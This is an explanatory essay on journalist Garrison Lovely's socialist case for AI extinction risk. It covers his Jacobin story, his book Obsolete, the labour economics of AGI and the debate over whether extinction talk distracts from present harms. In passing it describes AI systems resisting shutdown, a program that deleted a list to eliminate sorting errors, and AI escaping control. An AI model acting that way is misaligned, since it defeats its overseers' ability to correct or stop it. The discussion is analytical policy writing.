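# Garrison Lovely's left-wing case for AI safety

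## Who is Garrison Lovely, and what debate did he enter?

Garrison Lovely is an American journalist who argues that socialists and progressives should treat the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) as their own cause. He says the companies that could bring about extinction are also trying to replace human labour and keep the proceeds, so the left already has reasons to stop them.

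He made the case in a January 2024 cover story for the American socialist magazine Jacobin, and again in a 2026 book, *Obsolete*. Both use some terms from AI research, and much of the disagreement is about what those terms mean.

The leading AI companies say openly that they want to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In his Jacobin story *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Lovely (2024) gave the usual definition of AGI, a system at least as good as people at almost any intellectual task. OpenAI instead defines it as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In *Obsolete*, Lovely starts from OpenAI's definition. He thinks talk of a new kind of mind draws attention away from the companies' goal, a machine that produces labour, and he calls their effort to build it the Obsoleting Project.

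A superintelligence would be far more capable than any human at nearly all tasks. Many researchers who expect one think AGI would quickly lead to it. If an AI system could do the work of a human scientist, its owner could run an enormous number of copies, have them design better AI systems, and then have those systems design even better ones. Researchers call this loop an "intelligence explosion". Some of them think the danger does not depend on it, since enough copies of a human-level system might also overpower people.

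Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The second case would include a world in which people survive but machines make all the important decisions and nobody can reverse this.

Most people who worry that AI could harm humans are concerned about the goals it might pursue, rather than expecting it to turn evil. Developers train a modern AI system on large amounts of data and see how it behaves, instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and they have no reliable way to make its goals match complex human values. A system that pursues a goal very competently will deal with whatever stands in its way, and that might include people, for instance if they try to switch it off. Lovely borrowed the physicist Stephen Hawking's illustration that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may flood an anthill without hating ants.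 He also gave a small real example, in which a program meant to eliminate sorting errors in a list deleted the list. That example supports only the claim that software can satisfy a goal in a way its makers did not want. Whether an AI system could ever defeat humanity depends on how capable such systems become, which is what much of the debate is about.

The idea reached a wide public in May 2023, when researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's highest prize for their work on the methods behind today's AI, headed the list of signatories, followed by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the heads of other top AI companies. Nearly seven hundred people eventually signed, most of them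 academics.

It seems that many researchers would estimate the danger from AI when asked, but few were doing anything about it. A 2022 survey that Lovely cited found that nearly half of the machine learning researchers who answered saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. But when Lovely asked Bengio how many people in the field paid attention to the question, Bengio guessed 5 percent, up from about 0.1 percent.

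### The three camps

In the Jacobin story, Lovely sorted the people arguing about AI into three camps. One of them, the AI safety camp, thinks that AI will become extremely capable and could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Many of its members come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, although the worry is older than EA and has spread well beyond it. People in this camp fear different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to popularise the extinction argument, wants to put the world's AI hardware under international supervision so that nobody can build a superintelligence. Others worry more about the near term and about weaker systems that could help someone make a biological weapon.

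The AI ethics camp studies the harm that existing systems do. Joy Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, two of the computer scientists Lovely interviewed, became known for research on discriminatory and faulty AI models. Researchers in this camp tend to regard AI as biased, brittle and prone to making things up, and they fear that institutions will trust it with too much anyway. They described to Lovely a future with more racial discrimination in prison and loan decisions, more workplaces run like Amazon warehouses, and a richer technology elite. Most of them do not expect extinction, and many think that talk of it distracts from these problems.

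That view is still current on the left. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, the technology journalist Brian Merchant (2026) wrote flatly that AI will not exterminate the human race, though he added that the fear might help the movement against the big technology companies. The claim that AI is not much good has held up less well. In *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Lovely's book for Jacobin, Christopher Webb opens with a software engineer who dreads his colleagues asking why he doesn't just give a hard problem to Claude, Anthropic's AI system. When he does, Claude produces an impressive solution within minutes.

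Lovely called the third camp the boosters; another common name is accelerationists. They think powerful AI can be built and want it as soon as possible. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, their best-known voice, expects AI to bring an age of abundance and sees regulation as the real danger. He has written that any slowdown will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and that such deaths are "a form of murder". A mostly online network called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, takes the position further, and some people close to it do not mind if AI replaces humanity. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the training method called reinforcement learning, told Lovely that human understanding and consciousness could go on "without meat humans".

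Safety advocates agree with the boosters, and disagree with most of the ethics camp, about how powerful AI will become. Neither Andreessen nor the ethics researchers are convinced that AI will cause extinction. Andreessen expects very powerful AI to be good for people, while the ethics researchers doubt that it will become so powerful. Sutton seems to accept much of what Yudkowsky predicts but does not think it would be a tragedy.

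Alliances shift again over what to do about AI companies. In an interview with Spencer Greenberg, *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?* (2024), Lovely pointed out that people in both the safety and the ethics camps want legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and want the companies held liable for harm their models do. The camps disagree more about licensing, which would require companies to get government approval before building very large models. Safety advocates proposed it, and some ethics researchers replied that only the richest firms could afford to comply. The camps also disagree about whether companies should publish their models for anyone to download and alter. Many ethics researchers come from universities, where open science is the norm, while many safety advocates fear that users will strip out the safeguards. But neither camp is united, and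 some safety researchers favour publication because it lets outsiders study the models.

Dividing the debate into three camps already improves on the two that newspapers often present. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argued that even the familiar "ethics" and "safety" camps are largely stereotypes, which overlap, contain internal disagreements and leave many people out. They did find real differences. The deepest is probably over how likely AI is to escape human control, because that affects much else, including how urgent the problem seems and where each side thinks money should go. The two sides also differ in values, since safety research mostly aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics research gives priority to those who carry the heaviest burdens now. They also have a good deal in common, including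 worries about competitive pressure and weak accountability in the industry.

Individuals are often hard to place in one camp. Sam Bowman, an AI professor who signed the extinction statement, has also done research on reducing algorithmic bias and reviewed papers for the main AI ethics conference. Party politics is not much of a guide either. Lovely notes in his book that Elon Musk has been on the same side as a large service workers' union, against Andreessen and the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi. By the autumn of 2026, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, described a range of competing voices and ideologies where others still saw two sides. Lovely's map works better as a rough guide to who believes what about AI's power than as a guide to alliances.

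### What the left was saying

Before 2024, by Lovely's account, socialists who wrote about AI usually focused on discrimination or on what automation would do to workers when unions were weak. They could draw on the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) and a 2018 paper on algorithmic bias by Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, both of which had won wide public attention. In 2023, Jacobin ran articles on ChatGPT and job losses, and on Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government used to pursue welfare recipients for debts. Lovely found the left "conspicuously quiet" about the possibility that advanced AI could kill everyone.

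Lovely had an interest in saying so, since it made his own article seem more needed, but an earlier exchange supports his claim. When Lovely promoted a 2022 essay that mentioned AI risk, Nathan Robinson, the editor of the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, responded with scorn. According to the blog post *Nathan Robinson’s Primary Argument Against AI Risk*, Robinson thought the danger sounded like science fiction and liked to call it a "hypothetical computer monster". The post is hostile to Robinson and may not present his reasons fairly. Even so, Robinson later interviewed Lovely about the Jacobin story for Current Affairs' *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, and introduced the conversation as one about real harms and how to avoid "a nightmarish future".

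Lovely gave Greenberg several explanations for the silence. Few people who care a lot about technology are leftists, and some are hostile to the left. Leftists associate fear of AI with San Francisco and with people they regard as political enemies. The few left-wing writers who followed the subject doubted that the technology would matter much. Lovely thought this odd, given that a group of unelected capitalists had announced a plan to replace human labour.

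### From McKinsey to *Obsolete*

Before he became a technology reporter, Lovely worked for the management consultancy McKinsey & Company. He interned there in 2015, at 21, when New York City had hired the firm to help reduce violence at the Rikers Island jail. He joined full-time the next year, and in early 2017 he worked on a project for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American deportation agency. The goals his team received included "Remove people faster". When a senior partner told the staff that the firm "does execution, not policy", Lovely asked what, then, would have stopped it from helping the Nazis buy barbed wire for their camps.

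He first wrote about the firm anonymously, in *McKinsey & Company* (Current Affairs, 2019). Four years later, he identified himself as the essay's author in *Confessions of a McKinsey Whistleblower* (Lovely, 2023), a cover story for the left-wing magazine The Nation that described both projects. He had also been a source for *When McKinsey Comes to Town*, a book by the reporters Walt Bogdanich and Mike Forsythe. He acknowledged in the Nation story that some of its details rest on his memory alone, because hardly any McKinsey employees will talk to reporters. He concluded from the job that likeable, well-meaning colleagues could do a great deal of harm if the firm's incentives encouraged it. His reporting on AI companies also focuses more on incentives than on intentions.

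Lovely told Greenberg that McKinsey and the election of Donald Trump pushed him to the left, and that he came across effective altruism at about the same time. He saw little tension between left-wing politics and effective altruism. As he understood them, both hold that a stranger on the other side of the world matters as much as a neighbour. Some people are billionaires while others die of preventable diseases. Lovely wanted to keep both the effective altruist's response, which is to tell people to donate more, and the socialist's, which is to ask why society distributes its wealth that way.

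Jacobin had meanwhile published Lovely's articles on solitary confinement, a Queens prosecutor's election and the politics of rock musicians. He first tried to join his two commitments there in September 2022, a year before the Nation story, in *The Socialist Case for Longtermism*. The article defended longtermism, the view that the interests of people who will live in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Lovely used an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit: if someone leaves broken glass in the woods and it cuts a child a hundred years later, the delay is no excuse. He thought socialists already accepted this when they talked about climate change. He also thought longtermism was not inherently a billionaires' idea, even though billionaires had made it famous.

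The January 2024 cover story was a much larger project. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a post in his newsletter Obsolete, Lovely wrote that he had spent five months on it and had interviewed or corresponded with three dozen people. They included Bengio, Yudkowsky, Buolamwini, Raji and Sutton, as well as the philosopher David Chalmers, the sceptical complexity researcher Melanie Mitchell and staff at leading AI companies. He questioned people from the safety and ethics camps, but Andreessen, the most prominent booster, had blocked him online long before and appears only through his published essays.

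AI has been his main subject since. The newsletter, also called *Obsolete*, covers AI's economics and geopolitics. In August 2024 he wrote for The Nation about the industry's opposition to a California AI safety bill. The magazine's *Garrison Lovely* page also lists "Freeze AI!", a September 2026 article on what opponents of AI could learn from the campaign for a nuclear freeze. For a time he was a Reporter in Residence at the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The Omidyar Network's profile, *Garrison Lovely*, gives his book an earlier subtitle, *Power, Profit, and the Race for Machine Superintelligence*. When OR Books and The Nation published it in 2026, the subtitle was *The AI Industry's Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace Us—and How to Stop It*, which refers to labour instead of superintelligence.

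Critics of AI safety often ask who pays for it. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, ties the talk of doom to a powerful technology elite and to effective altruism (EA). Lovely disclosed his links to EA in the Jacobin story. He had received a one-time grant from EA Funds, which receives money from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy was then the leading funder of AI safety organisations, many of which appear in the article. Since 2017 he had also given 10 to 20 percent of his income to charities working on global health and against factory farming, volunteered organising a local EA group, and worked for a global poverty nonprofit close to the movement.

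The grant supported his work at New York Focus, a nonprofit newsroom that covers New York politics, so it is weak evidence that anyone paid for his opinions about AI. The volunteering and the donations are probably more informative. Lovely came to the subject through effective altruism, but from the part focused on poverty and animals. He wrote that he had at first viewed the movement's AI people "with some wariness", because so much avoidable suffering was already going on.

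## How does he argue that AI risk is a left-wing cause?

The Jacobin story is mostly about companies. Lovely does describe how a superintelligence might overpower people, but he spends more time on why businesses would build one despite the danger. He never sets the argument out in steps. It runs roughly like this:

1. AI companies compete for profit, so they cut corners on safety and leave everyone else to bear the risk.
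2. An obedient AGI would be the ideal worker for capital, so companies will build one if they can.
3. The abilities that would make it such a good worker would also make it dangerous.
4. Once a system was powerful enough to threaten humanity, so much money would depend on it that nobody could easily switch it off.
5. The conflict that matters is therefore between companies trying to make AI more powerful and profitable and people trying to make it reflect values that clash with profit. Lovely calls this "capitalism versus humanity".

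His evidence about competition comes largely from 2023. When OpenAI's technology threatened its search business, Google declared a "code red" and rushed out a chatbot called Bard over the objections of its staff. Employees internally called Bard "a pathological liar". Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said he doubted that anyone's intentions mattered much under such intense pressure. Bard was not a dangerous system, so the episode shows little more than haste. The imbalance in resources is perhaps more worrying. Companies invested more than $600 billion in AI between 2020 and 2022, while a September 2022 estimate found only four hundred people working full-time on AI safety.

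An obedient AGI would be the perfect worker, an idea familiar to readers of Marx. It would never tire, take a bathroom break or join a union, and it would cost only the computing power needed to run it. Ajeya Cotra, who researched AI risk at Open Philanthropy, told Lovely that a maximally efficient market economy would end up without people, because humans are "very inefficient creatures for making money".

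Lovely then connects this to the safety camp's argument. He quotes a 2023 position paper, whose first authors are Bengio and Hinton, on how AI systems can act faster than people, absorb more knowledge and run as millions of copies. Employers would pay for these abilities, which would also help a system that had escaped human control.

Lovely has to explain why companies that want an obedient worker would release a dangerous system that disobeys. He answers that companies can want obedience without knowing how to produce it, and that competition will push them to release the system anyway. Three sceptics, Oren Etzioni, Melanie Mitchell and Sarah Myers West, told him in 2023 that they had seen no convincing evidence of AI becoming more autonomous. Their objection is much weaker now that AI agents carry out long engineering tasks with little supervision.

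As for simply unplugging a dangerous system, Lovely suggests it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange.

### The OpenAI board crisis

His main example is OpenAI, which had tried to protect itself from the pressure to make money. It was controlled by a nonprofit board whose legal duty was to "humanity", not to investors. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, saying vaguely that he had not been candid. By early Monday Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, had announced that Altman would start a research lab there, with a job for every OpenAI employee. The vast majority of them signed a letter threatening to leave. They also had money at stake, because the firing disrupted a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Early on Wednesday OpenAI announced that Altman was returning, and most of the directors behind the firing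 lost their seats.

Lovely writes that later reporting suggested the directors had gradually stopped trusting Altman and had no immediate safety worry in mind. He rejects the explanation that many people online had assumed, that the board acted because Altman was selling AI products too aggressively at the expense of safety.

The crisis suggests that a board's formal powers are weak when a large investor and nearly all the staff stand to lose money, and that anyone trying to shut down a valuable AI system would meet similar opposition. But it is not an example of capitalists overruling people who wanted to switch off a dangerous machine, and the board barely explained itself. Directors who had clear evidence of danger and were willing to publish it might have kept more of the staff on their side.

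### Companies as misaligned optimisers

Many of the people Lovely interviewed compared corporations to superintelligences. A corporation can do things that none of its members could do alone, and it pursues profit even when this harms people. In the language of AI safety, it is a misaligned optimiser, meaning it is very good at raising one score and neglects whatever the score leaves out. Lovely's example is ExxonMobil, which knew by 1977 that its product caused global warming. The company lied to the public about this while building its oil platforms higher to allow for rising seas.

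The comparison is useful for persuading socialists, who already believe that an organisation can do enormous harm even if nobody in it wants to. It is weaker as evidence about AI. Corporations consist of people, who can leak documents, go on strike or refuse an order, and they act slowly enough for governments to respond. An AI system might have none of these limits. Humanity has also survived several centuries of corporations, so someone who takes the comparison literally could conclude that misaligned optimisers are bad but not fatal.

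Lovely also makes the tactical argument that socialists are "ceding their seat at the table". If only technologists admit that AI is improving quickly, politicians will listen mainly to them. He adds that many of the first people to take extinction seriously did very theoretical research or founded AI companies, whereas a different type of person would have tried to stop anyone from building the technology. The tactical argument applies even for readers who think extinction is fantasy, because somebody will still decide what values powerful AI systems serve. The philosopher David Chalmers told Lovely that he was not sure he trusted technology companies to decide that.

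### How likely does it have to be?

Chalmers also told Lovely that we don't need to be certain human-level AI is coming before we worry about it: "If it's 5 percent, that's something we have to worry about."

The 5 percent here is the chance that human-level AI arrives, which is different from the chance that it kills everyone. To get from one to the other we need a second number:

expected deaths = chance of human-level AI × chance that it causes extinction if it arrives × number of people alive

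If the second probability is 10 percent, then with eight billion people alive, the expected deaths are 0.05 × 0.10 × 8 billion, or 40 million. If it is only 1 percent, the figure is still 4 million. Lovely thinks that averaging expert surveys might give a chance of extinction of at least a few percent. A 3 percent chance would mean 240 million expected deaths.

The calculation depends heavily on probabilities that nobody knows how to measure. If the chance that human-level AI causes extinction is one in a billion, the expected number of deaths is less than one. Given what AI systems can now do, 5 percent seems far too low for the chance that human-level AI arrives, so most of the disagreement today is about how likely it would be to cause extinction. Lovely admits that deferring to experts on that question could leave you more confused.

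The argument also depends on multiplying the size of a harm by its probability. Many people resist doing this when the probability is tiny, because any wild story would then deserve attention if the imagined disaster were big enough. Five percent is not that small, and people insure their houses against much smaller risks.

Finally, the argument assumes that we can reduce the danger without giving up too much. In the first example, a policy that removed a tenth of the risk would save 4 million lives on average. But Andreessen could use the same arithmetic to count the people who would die because a medical advance came late. Lovely would probably answer that extinction also prevents every future generation from existing, which makes it much worse than a disaster that people survive. Readers who give future people less weight will find the comparison closer. Nothing in the calculation is specifically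 left-wing.

### A machine that produces labour

Lovely's 2026 book puts the left-wing part of the case first. In his announcement of it, *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, he argues that a machine that produces labour would differ from earlier machines. Owners have long used machines to replace some workers, as tractors replaced people with scythes, but they have still needed humans, who take years to raise and educate. A machine that could do any job would remove that limit. Lovely calls the project an "inequality engine" because it turns huge amounts of capital into other people's unemployment. He adds that AI companies built it by taking humanity's collective work without asking.

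In 2024, the worst outcome Lovely described was AI escaping its owners' control. In the book, he argues that AI would be a disaster for anyone who lives on wages even if it worked exactly as its owners intended. A socialist can therefore reject the extinction argument and still want to stop the AI companies.

Lovely also widens what AI researchers call the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the right goals. He divides it into four layers, which together he calls the "alignment polycrisis". The technical layer is getting a machine to do what you want, and the normative layer is wanting the right things. The economic layer is that companies without regulation will do only as much alignment work as helps them compete. The geopolitical layer comes from fear of foreign rivals. Politicians and companies often invoke this fear cynically, and it speeds up the race they warn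 about.

He concludes that solving the alignment problem is "neither necessary nor sufficient". It is presumably not necessary because people could choose not to build the machines that would need aligning. It would not be sufficient because a perfectly obedient machine could still put everyone out of work on its owner's behalf. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* summarises a similar worry from the computer scientist David Duvenaud, that AI could quietly outcompete people in every part of society without any system going rogue.

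Lovely calls this position "AI reform". Unlike those who dismiss AI as a scam, he thinks the technology behind today's systems is "incredible", but he says the wrong people are using it for the wrong things. He also rejects the safety movement's focus on technical fixes. When he announced the book to effective altruists, he warned them that it was "not orthodox AI safety translated for a lay audience" and asked them to criticise it in public.

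### Is AI already taking jobs?

If AGI is a machine for producing labour, the early signs should be in the job market. Lovely begins *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026), an October article in Jacobin adapted from the book, with Charles Babbage. Babbage designed forerunners of the computer in the nineteenth century. He also wanted to divide work into small, measurable tasks, partly so that employers could watch their workers and eventually replace them. Lovely draws on the AI scholar Meredith Whittaker, who traces these methods to slave plantations.

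This history is good evidence about what employers want, as is Bengio's remark to Lovely that the chief executives he talks to will automate jobs as fast as they can. Lovely also cites a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which more than 40 percent of large employers expected automation to shrink their workforce by 2030. But the forum announced the same report with a headline about 78 million new job opportunities by then. Lovely also compares OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which are worth between $140 million and $167 million per employee, with the most valuable companies of recent decades, which were worth at most $30 million per employee. Those valuations include investors' hopes about the future, so they are weak evidence that machines are already doing the work.

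The most direct evidence comes from Stanford economists who looked at payroll data. By Jacobin's account, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the fields most exposed to AI fell 16 percent in just over a year. We would expect such a drop if companies were giving junior tasks to AI, but high interest rates or a correction after technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic could also reduce hiring of beginners. AI becomes the better explanation if young workers in exposed jobs do worse than both their older colleagues and young people in other jobs at the same firms. Even then, the figure covers only one age group in selected occupations, so it doesn't measure AI's effect on employment as a whole.

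Others on the left see the job market differently. In Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026), Nuno Teles argues that spending on data centres and power supplies may be creating more jobs than AI destroys. He points out that people also predicted mass unemployment from computers in the 1990s and from robots in 2013. Unemployment was high both times, but he blames recessions and austerity. Teles expects employers to use AI to make jobs less skilled and push down pay.

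An old dispute about machinery underlies this argument. Some nineteenth-century economists held that when machines make goods cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, and the displaced workers find jobs producing those. Marx doubted that this would happen automatically, but he accepted that new kinds of work might appear. The AI Lovely describes would leave displaced workers without this way back into work, because it could do the new jobs too. He and Teles therefore disagree largely about whether AI will replace some kinds of labour or all of them, and a fall in hiring among 22-year-olds is consistent with either.

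### Why stop AI instead of socialising it?

If Lovely is right about the companies, a socialist might want the public to own AI, so that machines do the drudgery and everyone shares the proceeds. Teles wants something like this, and warns the left against the "temptations of Luddism". *AI Replacement Theory* (2026), an article from Reform and Revolution, a caucus of the Democratic Socialists of America, also starts from the idea that socialists want as little labour as possible, but it argues that under capitalism the workers AI replaces end up unemployed. Coffin (2026), in *Anti-AI's Cultural Moment Is Over*, goes further and suggests that AI is starting to make it harder for corporations to control how people make and distribute things.

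Public ownership would reduce part of the danger. A public agency would have no shareholders and could delay a release without losing customers to a competitor. Voters might also choose better goals for AI than a company would. But the technical problem of controlling a system's goals would remain, and rivalry between countries could get worse if other governments saw a national AI programme as a weapons project.

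This is a problem for the slogan "capitalism versus humanity". An earlier heading in the same Jacobin story, "Capitalism Makes It Worse", is easier to defend. Lovely did say in the story that domestic regulation alone would not be enough. He also reported 2023 research that put Chinese language models two to three years behind American ones and suggested that an American slowdown would slow China too. The gap has since shrunk to months, which makes that research less reassuring now.

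Lovely writes in the book that he had looked for moderate proposals, such as building a "pause button", because he was afraid that people would call him naive. He eventually decided that the only way to avoid all the dangers of machines that can fully replace human labour is to stop trying to build them. The chapter "Stopping the Obsoleting Project" comes before "Actually Democratic AI", and that order makes sense on his premises. Workers can demand a share of the wealth because employers need them, and they would lose that power once machines did the work. In his October article he compares the result to musical chairs, with everyone stuck with whatever wealth they had when their labour stopped being worth paying for.

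Lovely made the demand again in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) quotes Coxon's statement that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". In *We have started losing control of AI*, an essay for the Guardian, Lovely responded that it was time to shut AI down and wrote that the warning "wasn't news to me". Coxon's statement is good evidence that people inside the companies are afraid, because he gave up his job to make it, but it doesn't settle whether their fears are correct.

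Lovely wants to stop the attempt to replace people, but he does not object to machine learning in general. That makes his position less Luddite than it sounds, but the line is hard to draw because the same general-purpose model can help a chemist and replace a programmer. To enforce it, a government would probably need to control the largest data centres and decide what they were used for, which is a good part of what socialising AI would involve.

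Christopher Webb, who reviewed the book for Jacobin, grants that its central claim, that a tiny group is trying to make everyone else obsolete, might sound tendentious or even paranoid, but he says AI companies have been remarkably candid about wanting to do away with human labour. He notes that Lovely treats obsolescence as a problem of political economy, while other recent books start with workers. The magazine presents the book as an alternative to both utopian and apocalyptic views of AI, but one that depends on constraining the power of the technology industry, and it leaves open who would do this.

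### The Nuclear Freeze

Lovely calls for a mass movement modelled on the campaign against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) describes how Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She thought earlier campaigns had failed to attract the public because they were too technical and asked one side to disarm alone. That year, 59 percent of voters in three Massachusetts districts approved a freeze, in places that Ronald Reagan carried. In June 1982, about a million people marched to Central Park in New York, the largest protest in American history at that time. Later ballots covered about a third of the American electorate, and the freeze won almost everywhere. Catholic bishops and retired admirals supported it alongside pacifists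 and unions.

Lovely credits the nuclear freeze movement with Reagan's later turn towards arms control, and says that studying it helped convince him that stopping AI is possible. Conservatives view the movement less favourably. Rothman (2026), in the National Review article *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of the freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

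The history does show that a simple demand can win over people who disagree about almost everything else. Because the freeze would have bound both superpowers, its supporters could also answer the fear of falling behind a rival. An AI treaty could likewise bind rival countries. But private companies own AI, whereas two governments controlled nearly all the world's nuclear weapons. Many people also use AI every day, while few voters would have minded going without new warheads. Inspectors would also find it harder to recognise a forbidden training run than a missile test, although the largest runs need enormous numbers of specialised chips.

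It is also hard to say how much the protesters contributed to Reagan's change of mind, since Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in 1985. The two governments signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles, but they never adopted the freeze. A similar result for AI would be a significant achievement, but well short of the complete stop Lovely thinks is necessary.

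## Does talk of extinction distract from the harms AI does now?

Many critics would reply to Lovely that talk of extinction draws attention, money and law-making away from the harms AI does now. In 2023 the editors of the journal Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to *Big bang, low bar*, an academic response to their editorial. The objection also comes from outside the left. Jacobin's review of *Obsolete* notes that accelerationists make it because they don't want hypothetical threats to decide policy. Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, warned in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that people who blindly believe the extinction story will miss real risks such as economic upheaval.

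The objection combines four claims: that attention is limited, that the industry spreads fear of extinction for its own benefit, that safety groups have more money and influence than ethics researchers, and that AI is too weak to cause extinction. Someone could accept one and reject the rest, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Does extinction crowd out other worries?

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which criticizes the big technology companies, called extinction narratives "a play to take all the air out of the room". She thinks they are meant to prevent meaningful action now. Talk of extinction could crowd out other issues even if nobody intended it to, since a legislature can hold only so many hearings. Some safety advocates have admitted to neglecting present harms. Lovely quotes Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, who wrote in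 2022 that some people working on long-term AI policy "ignore, minimize, or just not consider" them.

In the Jacobin story, Lovely reported the safety camp's answer that AI can cause harm now and also end the world later. That is true, but two real problems can still compete for attention. He addressed this better in a 2026 podcast conversation with the software writer Patrick McKenzie, *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. He acknowledged the reply that attention and political capital are finite. He also said that news articles had mentioned AI and bias more often since ChatGPT appeared, but that mentions of existential risk had risen more. If so, researchers who study bias have gained coverage, but less than their rivals have, and he conceded that they might reasonably feel they were losing.

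The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

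Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines.

| What people rated | Scale | First result | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
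| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

A study that tests many hypotheses will find some effects by luck, and this one had 69 preregistered hypotheses. After a correction for this, only the two results in the top row and the February result in the second row remain statistically significant. The extinction headlines therefore made people somewhat more worried about extinction and, if anything, slightly more worried about what AI could do now. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

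The fall of 0.42 is the only result that supports the distraction objection, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not reappear in June, when the sample was larger. But half the people in the May study were British and everyone in the June study was American, so a difference between the two countries might also explain why the results differed.

These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or job losses. They provide much less evidence about the effects of months of coverage, and almost none about legislators or funders. A survey respondent can rate every risk as high, but a foundation cannot spend the same dollar on two problems. Hoes qualified her claim in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present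 ones.

For legislators, we have only examples. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to share safety test results, but only for models probably larger than any they had trained by then. Myers West called such thresholds a "massive carveout". Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a safety think tank, told Lovely that he wanted some rules for current models too, but thought regulating systems nobody had built was much easier politically. This is probably the best example of crowding out, since politicians could appear to act on AI without regulating products already on sale. But the declaration that 28 countries signed days later at Britain's AI Safety Summit recognised existing harms as well as problems of control.

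Since then, enthusiasm for AI may have displaced both kinds of worry. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that opportunity rather than risk was driving many political decisions in 2025 and 2026.

Extinction talk could also make other warnings sound silly. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini says many reasonable researchers he talks to find the doom argument so much like science fiction that they also dismiss risks that are a few years away or already here, such as students relying on AI and not learning. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not led to lasting public action, but that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, safety campaigners who lead with extinction are mostly hurting their own cause.

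### Is the fear a marketing campaign?

Critics have often suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, or to help them write the rules. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Merchant (2026) asked in *AI may “kill all humans,” industry leaders say* how much of the talk was "doom marketing", and why companies that saw even a small chance of killing everyone were still building the technology.

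Ajeya Cotra, the Open Philanthropy researcher, found the suspicion frustrating. She told Lovely that fear of extinction is "a very anti-industry belief to have", because if a product might kill everyone, the law should restrict its makers very stringently. Lovely replied to the suspicion by looking at who signed the 2023 extinction statement. The only signatory who ran a publicly traded company was Dustin Moskovitz, who funds AI safety. Nobody from Amazon, Apple or IBM signed, nor did any Meta executive. Lovely asked why the leaders of the big technology firms hadn't added their names if those firms wanted to spread the story.

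His test depends on whom we count. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did sign, and their companies' reputations depended most on having the most powerful AI. The missing names are good evidence that the technology industry as a whole was not running a campaign, but they don't show whether the leaders who signed were sincere, looking for publicity, or both.

Sam Altman's record is more useful, because his position changed over time. Months before he cofounded OpenAI, when he had no AI product to sell, he said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". In January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". When senators asked him a similar question under oath that May, he did not mention extinction, and by November he was predicting "the best world ever". If talk of extinction were mainly a sales pitch, we would expect him to use it more as OpenAI's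 sales grew, but he used it less.

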